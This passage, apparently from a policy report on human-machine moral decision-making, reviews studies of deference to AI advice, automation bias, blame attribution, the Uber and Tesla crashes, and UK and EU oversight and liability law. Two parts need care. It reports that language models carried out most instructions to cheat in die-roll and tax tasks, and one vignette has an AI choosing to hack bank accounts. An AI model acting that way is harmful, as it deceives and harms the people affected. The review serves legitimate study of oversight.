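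The researchers then recruited 1,851 US residents, each of whom read one of the six answers before judging one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In the bridge dilemma, someone can save the five only by pushing a large stranger into the trolley's path. Some participants learned that the advice came from ChatGPT, while others were told that the same words came from a "moral advisor".

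In both dilemmas, people approved of the sacrifice more often if they had read advice in favour of it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's judgement. The advice had almost the same effect whether or not participants knew that a chatbot had written it.

The participants didn't notice how much the advice had influenced them. Eighty per cent said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements they thought they would have made also differed according to which advice they had read, which shouldn't happen if they could discount its influence. They estimated that only 67 per cent of other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

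The analysis covers only the 767 people who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice afterwards, so it applies to attentive readers. Because everyone received one of two opposite pieces of advice, the experiment shows how far apart the advice pushed people, but not how many changed their minds. Participants read a transcript instead of talking to the chatbot, and no real lives were at stake.

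Later studies support the main finding, with exceptions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people, in which the chatbot's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions were hard to shift, particularly those based on negative emotions. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff tested nine dilemmas about sacrificing people and found that advice to respect a moral rule influenced their decisions, but advice to produce the best overall result had little effect. AI and human advisers again had similar effects. In a second study, with twenty everyday dilemmas, both selfish and unselfish advice influenced people's decisions.

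People are open to moral advice in general, and they treat a program's advice much as they treat a person's. But a program that gives strange advice about refused medicine could influence every nurse whose employer has bought it, while a colleague who gives the same advice might influence only the five nurses on her ward.

### Three months with a robot

A nurse might learn to resist a program she had worked with for months. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 62 US military cadets. For three months of a course, 41 of them worked with a humanoid robot that helped with intelligence gathering and threat analysis, while the other 21 had a human in the same role. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (6 million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians (4 million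 deaths).

Each cadet made a choice before hearing from the adviser. The adviser then recommended in writing that the cadet minimize total deaths, and the cadet chose again. Of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human adviser. When the adviser next recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. Slightly more than half of the 30 ended with their original choice.

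Some cadets rejected the robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But overall, robot advisers swayed cadets as much as human ones did, and few cadets in either group said they were just following the adviser. They gave moral reasons, which changed with the advice. In the robot group, 49 per cent mentioned reducing total deaths after the first recommendation, compared with 22 per cent after the second. Mentions of protecting civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent.

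This makes it hard to say whether the cadets were still exercising judgement. They were thinking about things that matter in a war, and a good adviser should remind people of what they have overlooked. But someone who had weighed both considerations properly at the start wouldn't need to change position every time an adviser mentioned one of them. Similarly, a nurse might give the man's family a sincere and sensible reason for leaving him alone, even though she would have given an equally sincere reason for calling a doctor if the program had emphasized his health instead of his wishes.

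The study has no comparison group of cadets who chose three times without advice, so some of the cadets who changed their answers might have done so anyway. It is also small, and it can't show what the cadets would do if real people were in danger.

### When a robot disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether people keep relying on their own evidence. In the experiment, 135 participants played drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say from memory which it contained. A robot then gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision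 was theirs, but its opinions were actually random.

The participants kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time when the robot agreed with them and reversed it 58.3 per cent of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but only 53.8 per cent were right after the robot disagreed.

Participants still did some thinking for themselves. If they had picked which answers to reverse at random, their accuracy would have fallen further, to about 46 per cent. They kept their first answer more often when it was right, and were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident beforehand.

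Some participants in this experiment faced a life-sized machine, while others saw it projected onto a screen. This made no difference to how often they gave in. A robot's presence may still put pressure on a patient, as discussed earlier, because accepting a cup from a robot standing over the bed is very different from agreeing with its opinion about a picture. In a second experiment, with robots shown only on screens, people trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

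The participants never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. Deferring to a partner that sounds competent may also be reasonable when you are only half sure what you saw. A nurse would usually have better evidence, such as a chart she can read again, and would eventually learn what happened to her patients, though perhaps too late to help the first few.

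### Staying alert beside a reliable machine

Following a machine counts as automation bias only if other evidence shows that the machine is wrong. The bias can lead a nurse to do something harmful because the program recommends it, or to overlook a danger because the program doesn't warn her. The missing call in the care-home case would be the second kind of error if the nurse had seen that the man looked grey and ignored it because the screen showed 2 per cent. The chatbot experiments aren't clear cases of automation bias, because nothing showed that the advice about the trolley was wrong.

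Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that users who first saw a machine make a correct suggestion relied on it more than users who first saw it make an incorrect one. If a program performs well in its first month in a care home, its later mistakes could therefore be harder to catch.

A nurse can also miss mistakes because they are rare. The 2026 editorial *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* lists reduced awareness of the situation and loss of skill among the risks of autonomous systems. Endsley and Kiris reported in 1995 that having too little to do can also make decisions worse.

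Invented numbers show how this can cancel out improvements in the machine.

| | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimates per 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Share the nurse catches | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong estimates that get past her | 10 | 9 |

The newer program makes a fifth as many mistakes, but the residents are hardly any safer. If the nurse checks 20 estimates a night at three minutes each, she spends an hour checking and finds a mistake only once every five nights, even if she misses nothing. With other residents waiting, she could reasonably decide to spend that hour on them instead. It would then be unfair to blame her for inattention, because her employer gave her a job that people do badly.

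People can also trust a machine too little, as Douer and Meyer's students did with the strong system. If a home simply tells its nurses to be more sceptical, they might start making this mistake instead.

### A machine as cover

The experiments so far concern people who receive a machine's advice. A person can also instruct a machine and leave it to act, as the care home's manager does when she approves the robot's settings. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied whether delegating in this way makes people less honest.

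In the first study, 597 people in the United States did a task with ten die rolls. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so they could make more money by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a program report for them, and instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, also let participants choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same.

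| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program following explicit rules | 75% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | 50% |
| By a program given a goal on a dial | 15% |

The explicit rules forced people to spell out the lie, for instance "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, they could ask for profit and let the program misreport the roll. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating feel less wrong, because people don't have to see themselves as having asked for it.

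The 15 per cent figure needs some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose a setting at random would have been honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the way they counted can't fully explain them.

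In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. In this die task and a similar one about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The machines, language models from 2023 and 2024, carried out about 60 per cent of these instructions in the tax task and about 95 per cent in the die task.

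Nobody in these studies controlled a robot, and the sums were tiny, so any lesson for the care home is an inference. If the robot used explicit rules, a manager who wanted to save money on doctors would have to write "do not call a doctor for confused residents after midnight". Few managers would write that down. If the supplier instead gave her a dial from "cautious" to "economical", she could get the same result by turning it, without thinking of any particular resident. The penalties in the deferral rule described earlier are settings like this dial. People seem to behave better when they have to read what they are asking for, which is another reason to prefer readable rules like the Andersons'.

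Replacing staff with robots would remove people who might refuse indecent instructions. A night nurse told to let confused residents sleep might ring a doctor anyway. A remote worker who only tells the robot whether a resident seems clear-headed is less likely to resist, because they may never learn that the manager's instructions are indecent.

Other studies of delegation have found mixed effects on how people treat others. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in dividing money with someone else gave significantly less, and those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. People who chose to use the AI may already have been planning to give less. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated their choices in a game where a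 group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegation may help when the main difficulty is sticking to a cooperative plan.

A person who keeps the final decision can also use a machine to excuse their own choice. In an abstract for the University of Kent's *Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2023), Beth Anne Helgason described a study in which 387 people rated job applicants. Those with negative attitudes towards Black people used an algorithm's advice to justify lowering their ratings of Black applicants. Raters' attitudes predicted their ratings more strongly with the advice than without it. These raters used the parts of the advice that suited them, which is the reverse of automation bias.

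At the same conference, Yuxin Liu raised a related problem for Giubilini and Savulescu's moral adviser. People decide how to use its advice with the same biases it is meant to correct. A nurse who finds a resident tiresome could follow the adviser when it recommends leaving him alone and overrule it when it doesn't, and her record would show a mix of agreement and disagreement that looks healthy.

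### Who feels responsible

Someone who feels responsible for a decision has a reason to check it. Military ethicists disagree about whether machines weaken this feeling. Optimists expect AI tools to reduce civilian casualties, while pessimists fear they will undermine soldiers' moral self-restraint, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?*

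In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack. They had to consider whether enemies were present and whether the attack might hurt others. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations.

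The cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. The experiment also measured their *sense of agency*, the feeling of making something happen, implicitly, without asking them about it. Researchers often do this by having people estimate the time between an action and its effect, which tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the effect. The cadets' implicit sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult situations.

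These results are compatible, because the first compares working with and without an AI, and the second compares difficult situations with ordinary ones. A cadet could feel strongly involved in a grave decision and still say that the AI shared the responsibility. The cadets' lower ratings don't show that they *were* less responsible. A nurse who feels that her program shares the blame may be wrong, and the family needn't agree with her.

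Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found the opposite. They asked people to imagine that they had processed bank loans with a teammate and that the team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal who had caused it. People took more responsibility themselves if the teammate was an AI than if it was a human, by 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in a study with 302 people, and by about 10 points in two later studies. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to choose, which leaves more of the responsibility with the human.

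But Salatino and colleagues compared having an AI with not having one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner. A nurse might feel most responsible when she decides alone, less so with a program, and least with another nurse. In that case, a program would weaken her feeling of responsibility if she had been working alone, but strengthen it if it replaced a colleague. This is only a possible way to reconcile the results, because no experiment here tested all three conditions together. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' experiment also read about a mistake instead of making one, and the researchers hadn't registered their analyses in advance.

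### Which arrangement the experiments tested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who receive a machine's advice and then decide for themselves.

| Research | What the person does | Closest arrangement | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Usually makes the final decision | Machine-augmented human cognition | Various AI systems |
| Krügel and colleagues | Judges a dilemma after reading advice | Machine-augmented human cognition | Chatbot |
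| Tossell and colleagues | Judges a dilemma before and after advice | Machine-augmented human cognition | Physical robot, with written advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Identifies a target before and after advice | Machine-augmented human cognition | Physical or projected robot |
| Salatino and colleagues | Decides whether to attack | Machine-augmented human cognition | AI in a simulation |
| Köbis and colleagues | Instructs a machine that then acts | Ethical robot, or the set-up of human-assisted machine cognition | Software |
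| Nyilasy and colleagues | Imagines sharing a mistake | Either hybrid | Imaginary AI |

None of these experiments put a person in the remote worker's position, answering one question for a machine that makes the decision. The die-roll studies are relevant to the manager who sets up such a machine, but not to the worker. Results from people who receive advice may carry over if the robot shows the worker its own guess, because the worker then also has a machine's opinion to accept or resist. If the robot asks an open question without showing a guess, the worker has nothing to defer to, and the more likely danger is a wrong answer like the one about the school bus.

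In both experiments with a robot in the room, a talking machine advised a healthy adult playing a military role. They don't show how a nurse or a sick man would behave with a robot that also carries medicine. The results from software apply most easily to care home tasks that don't involve the robot's body, such as when the nurse reads a number on a screen.

### Remedies people have tried

Earlier, this report suggested that a nurse should record her own opinion before she sees the program's estimate. The cadets and the drone players both answered before seeing the advice, but about half of the cadets still changed their minds, and the drone players reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Answering first didn't remove the advice's influence. It may have reduced it, but the experiments can't show this because neither included a group that saw the advice first.

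Recording the first answer still helps people see the kind of influence that ChatGPT's readers failed to notice. After a month, the home could count how often each nurse changed her mind and check whether the changes were improvements. It could also treat a change as a reason to look at the patient again instead of as a final decision. In human-assisted machine cognition, the solution is simpler because the robot needs an independent opinion. It can take the worker's first answer and never reveal its own.

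Telling people that ChatGPT's advice came from a machine had almost no effect on how much they followed it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that transparency isn't enough, and suggest teaching people to ask a chatbot for opposing arguments, though they didn't test this.

Tossell and colleagues similarly recommend that an adviser present competing values together. Their experiment presented them one after the other, and most of the cadets who had followed the first recommendation then moved towards the second. Seeing both sides may have restored their own judgement, or they may have moved because the second recommendation was closer to what many of them had originally chosen. An experiment that showed both at once would be a better test. For the nurse, the screen might display the risk to the man's health next to his reasons for refusing, without recommending either.

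In the 2024 review, adding an explanation or a statement of the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and machines did together, but in the 2026 review, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. Explanations can also make bad advice more persuasive. ChatGPT's advice about the trolley problem came with arguments that Krügel and colleagues called well phrased but not particularly deep, and it swayed people whichever side it took.

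Köbis and colleagues tried to limit dishonest delegation by adding warnings to the instructions that people had written for language models. A general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. The most effective warning prohibited the specific lie and came at the end of the user's own instructions. This suggests that "never leave a confused resident without telling a nurse" would be a better safeguard for a care robot than "act ethically", but somebody has to think of each prohibition beforehand. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers also ask for interfaces that make it harder to "hide behind the machine".

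People could also keep the option of doing the job themselves. After both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. This is an encouraging sign that people want to stay involved, but the option won't help a care home that uses robots because it can't find enough nurses.

Dividing the work may be more practical. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned the person and the machine separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a benefit. By 2026, with more evidence, pairs that divided the work did better, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the machine working alone. The researchers warn that this doesn't establish the cause. A care home could have the program estimate the medical danger from the chart while the nurse talks to the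 man and judges whether he understands what he is refusing. Neither would spend the night checking the other's work, and the nurse would get regular practice at the part that needs a person. She would still have to decide whether his wish outweighs the danger.

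## Whom the public, the courts and the law hold responsible

If the nurse decides that the man's wish outweighs the danger and he comes to harm, strangers will judge her, perhaps including an inspector, a jury and newspaper readers. Few of them will have heard of a control condition or a knowledge condition. Psychologists have studied how ordinary people assign blame when a machine is involved, mostly by having them read short invented stories.

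### When a driver and a car both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020) asked people in the United States about a car that kills a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, the human's blame score was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first study, which had 786 participants.

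The gap arose largely because people blamed the machine less when its backup was a human. A machine acting as the main driver scored 68 if its backup was another machine but 57 if its backup was a human, although it did the same thing in both stories. This suggests a company can reduce the blame it faces by putting a person next to its machine, even if the person makes no difference.

The gap was smaller in more realistic tests. It was 11 points out of 100 when 375 people read something that looked like a newspaper article, and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when a driver was also at fault. Their last study found the same tendency in 33 of 40 demographic groups, but such a small difference is a weak basis for predicting a verdict.

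Nyilasy and colleagues found that people take more responsibility for a shared mistake when their teammate is an AI. They also asked 602 people to judge a fictional bank employee who shared a mistake with a teammate. Participants assigned the employee 14 points more responsibility for a serious mistake, and 11 more for a minor one, if the teammate was an AI instead of a human. They may have assumed that the employee's job included checking the AI, which would be a reasonable assumption in most banks.

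### What the person asked for

How much people blame a machine also depends on how much it decided. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts.

| Story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
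| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to get money, and hacks | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points once the AI chose the method. It barely changed when the AI chose the goal as well.

This is worrying given the die-roll studies by Köbis and colleagues, in which people cheated most when they could give a program a vague goal. The public may also blame a manager less for turning a dial to "economical" than for writing an explicit rule. But the user in the second story asked for something innocent, so readers might be harsher on a manager who knew what the economical setting would do.

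Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and the user as less of a cause. So the public's judgement of the nurse could depend on whether the newspaper mentions the company that wrote her program.

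### Blaming the machine itself

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions people fell ill, and in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did.

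Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most. Participants blamed Jarvis much more when Jarvis knew, whatever kind of agent Jarvis was. They blamed the company and the employee about equally, and the robot somewhat less in most versions.

Strangely, the robot got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. That would fit the case of the nurse, but the evidence is weak, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

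In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) had two groups of about 200 people read about real defendants in Florida who wanted bail. In the first survey, an AI program or a human judge advised the judge who made the decision. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision alone.

People held the program and the human about equally to blame, and about equally responsible for compensating anyone harmed. However, blame and compensation had the lowest ratings in the survey, so people didn't blame either very much. They were slightly more willing to say that a human had the authority, skill and duty to do the job. Most of all, they wanted both to justify the decision or advice.

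The survey had no questions about the judge who followed the advice. That judge is in the nurse's position, so the survey can't show how people would divide the blame between a nurse and her program.

### What people's answers can't settle

These experiments show whom people blame, which is different from who deserves blame. Most participants in the bail surveys would probably agree on reflection that a program can't compensate anybody, because it has no money. Stuart and Kneer accept that people may be mistaken when they blame machines, but they study these judgements partly because a widespread mistake could still come to matter morally and legally.

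Computing professionals, engineers and ethicists have drawn up a rule that people who design, develop or deploy a computing system are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects, and share this responsibility with anyone who knowingly uses it as part of a larger system. In *Self-Driving Cars*, Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) apply this rule to the engineers who design such vehicles.

This conflicts with the ratings in Awad and Levine's study. A designer who can foresee that a car will fail to detect some pedestrians can foresee it whether or not a human is in the driving seat. The designer has reason to expect fewer deaths with a human there only if that person is likely to step in. Designers who know that bored people stop watching the road should expect the person in the car to do the same.

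### The moral crumple zone

The term *moral crumple zone* comes from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to EPIC, an organization that promotes the use of ethnography, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Blame can fall on the operator by accident as well as by design. The operator is easy to identify, was present and often did make some mistake, while the decisions that made the mistake likely may be years old and spread over several departments. In 2022 a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) report in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* that the child was blamed for breaking safety protocol, although a child of that age may struggle to follow one.

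But some operators who get the blame had plenty of control and used it badly, so they aren't moral crumple zones. To tell the difference, it helps to ask what the operator could have done and what happened to the others whose decisions contributed to the harm.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to take over if the car made a mistake.

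The NTSB, which is also investigating the school-bus incident in Austin, published its findings in 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software kept reclassifying her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

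Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced them all to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

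The legal outcome was much more one-sided than these findings. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide but pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

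Vasquez deserved some blame, because she had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests. She could brake, and the NTSB thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Watching a phone at the wheel is also widely known to be dangerous.

However, Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly, and had removed both the colleague who might have kept her alert and a system that might have braked for her. Those decisions had a wider effect than her lapse because they applied to every test car. The term "moral crumple zone" fits the way the criminal penalties fell, since the company's failures led to none, but it fits Vasquez's own conduct less well.

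### The jury in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went straight through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

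McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial, so Tesla was the only defendant. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

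As with Awad and Levine's stories, the jury blamed the human more than the machine's maker when both had made mistakes. But their fear that juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers looks exaggerated here, since the punitive damages alone exceeded the victims' entire compensation. The jurors had also heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's decisions, while participants in the experiments read a few paragraphs. One verdict can't show what other juries will do.

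McGee doesn't fit the description of a moral crumple zone either. His foot was on the accelerator, so he had more control over his car than Vasquez had over hers, and the verdict didn't protect the technology's maker. However, Tesla would have owed $86 million more in compensation if the jury had blamed it for everything.

If a court divided fault similarly in the care home case, with most of it on the nurse, and the supplier had to pay only its own share, the resident's family might have to get the rest from the nurse or the home's insurer.

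### Britain's rules for automated vehicles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of the question of who is responsible for self-driving vehicles on British roads. If the government has authorized a car's self-driving feature and the feature is on, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. Responsibility falls instead on a company that the Act calls the authorized self-driving entity. Regulators can fine this company or withdraw its authorization, and it commits an offence if it gives them false safety information or withholds information they need.

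Despite the immunity, the person in the seat must still have insurance and make sure that children wear seat belts. They also lose the immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so within the time allowed. If the warning came too late, they could be blamed for something they had no time to prevent, so the Act requires warnings that people can notice and that give them enough time to respond.

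Some vehicles will have nobody on board who could take over, so a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. For a driverless taxi, this duty falls on the business that runs the remote assistance, not on the individual worker assisting the car.

The Act wouldn't have helped Vasquez or McGee, because neither was using an authorized self-driving feature. Her car was a prototype, and his had a system that required him to keep watching. British law still treats people in that position as drivers, and they are the most likely to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always gets things right.

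Under an earlier law from 2018, the vehicle's insurer compensates victims without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A care home could make a similar arrangement with its insurer, although no such law covers care robots.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government set a target of putting the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

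### Oversight and compensation in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the organization that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

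These duties fall on companies and other organizations, not on the overseer. If the care home assigns oversight to an untrained nurse with no authority to call a doctor, the home has broken the rule. The nurse may still be at fault for something else, but Article 14 doesn't make her responsible for the machine.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as decisions about jobs or public benefits. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

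The EU's new product liability directive will begin sooner, covering products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own laws by that date. Like earlier product-liability rules, it makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It also makes clear that software counts as a product, and it covers defects that arise after the sale from updates or what a system learns, as long as these are within the manufacturer's control.

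Injured people often can't examine how a program works, which makes a defect hard to prove. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and to presume a defect if the product's technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The resident's family would have a better chance of finding out how the robot's program weighted his wish against the risk. They would still have to show that this weighting made the robot less safe than people were entitled to expect, and a robot that complies with a clear-headed refusal may not be defective.

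The Miami jury divided the fault, but the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when someone other than the victim also contributed to the harm. If a defective program and a careless nurse together injured a resident, the manufacturer would owe him full compensation, though it might be able to recover part of it from the home. Having a human in the system therefore protects the manufacturer less under the directive. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, which made up most of what Tesla owed.

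It also doesn't help people whose complaint is about carelessness rather than a defective product. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help them sue over harm involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. They will have to rely on national law.

### Whether people can do what oversight rules require

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and government, examined 41 policies that provide for human oversight of public bodies' algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and don't reliably notice when it is unfair or wrong.

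Green thinks such rules can do harm as well as fail to help. A public body can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who checks its output and say the public is safe. If something goes wrong, it can blame the official, so the rule meant to keep a person in control has created a moral crumple zone. According to University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, Elish has a similar concern about the assurance that human judgement can always override automation. She finds shared control more complicated in practice.

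The experiments with drone operators and cadets support Green's view that people are poor at resisting a machine's advice. Article 14 goes further than many of the rules he criticizes, because it names automation bias and makes designers deal with it. But the experiment with ChatGPT's moral advice suggests that people may be swayed even when they know the advice comes from a machine.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system narrows the overseer's choices. Their 274 participants watched videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times, and had a few seconds each time to choose what it should do. Six actions were possible, but for some participants an AI had disabled all but four, two or one. The AI always left the right action available, except in the last round, when every action led to a crash.

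Participants with only one action to choose from made the best decisions and felt the least responsible for the crash. They could reject the action, but hardly anyone did, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. Participants with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six but didn't choose any better.

A designer could therefore make overseers feel responsible by giving them a second option, even a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and say these shouldn't satisfy the AI Act. A nurse has only a pseudo-choice if her screen offers "approve" and "cancel" but no way to reach a doctor. She might feel guilty if the man came to harm, though she could have done nothing to help him.

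Oversight rules are still worth keeping. Overseers who miss subtle errors can catch obvious ones, such as a robot about to give a resident someone else's medicine. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues also gives some reason to expect oversight to help where the person is the better judge. Without a rule, a home could save money by having nobody on duty who can stop the robot.

Green wants a public body to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that tests support the planned form of human oversight. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan. This seems better than either trusting the overseers or removing them. A care home could test its nurses with planted errors before it starts using the program. If they catch only one in ten, the law shouldn't let the home list them as a safeguard, and it should be harder to blame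 a nurse for missing a later error.

### Separate rules for separate risks

Most of these laws start from a product or a kind of vehicle. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner instead start from the relationship between people and machines. They argue that this relationship creates three separate risks, each of which needs its own rule.

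In the first case, a machine makes a wrong decision of its own. Beckers and Teubner would treat the machine as an agent acting for whoever uses it, so the user would be liable for its wrong decisions much as an employer is liable for an employee's. If the care home's robot wrongly left a man alone, the home would have to compensate him even if it had chosen, maintained and supervised the robot carefully. Bryson fears that treating robots as legal persons would let companies escape their debts, but Beckers and Teubner's proposal gives the machine only a limited legal status and uses it to make the company pay.

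The second risk arises when nobody can separate the human's contribution from the machine's. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the wrong to the *hybrid* as a whole and make the businesses behind it pay, in shares that reflect how much each controls it and benefits from it. The third arises when many machines interact and nobody can trace the harm to any one of them. A fund financed by the industry would then compensate the victims.

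These rules don't exactly match the three arrangements in the care home, because they depend on whether people can separate the contributions, not on who makes the final decision.

| Arrangement | Nearest case under the British Act | Nearest rule in Beckers and Teubner |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical robot | An authorized self-driving feature is on, and the authorized company answers for the driving | The home is liable for the robot's wrong decision |
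| Machine-augmented human cognition | A driver uses an assistance system and remains responsible for the driving | Ordinary liability for the nurse's fault, or the rule for hybrids if nobody can separate her part from the program's |
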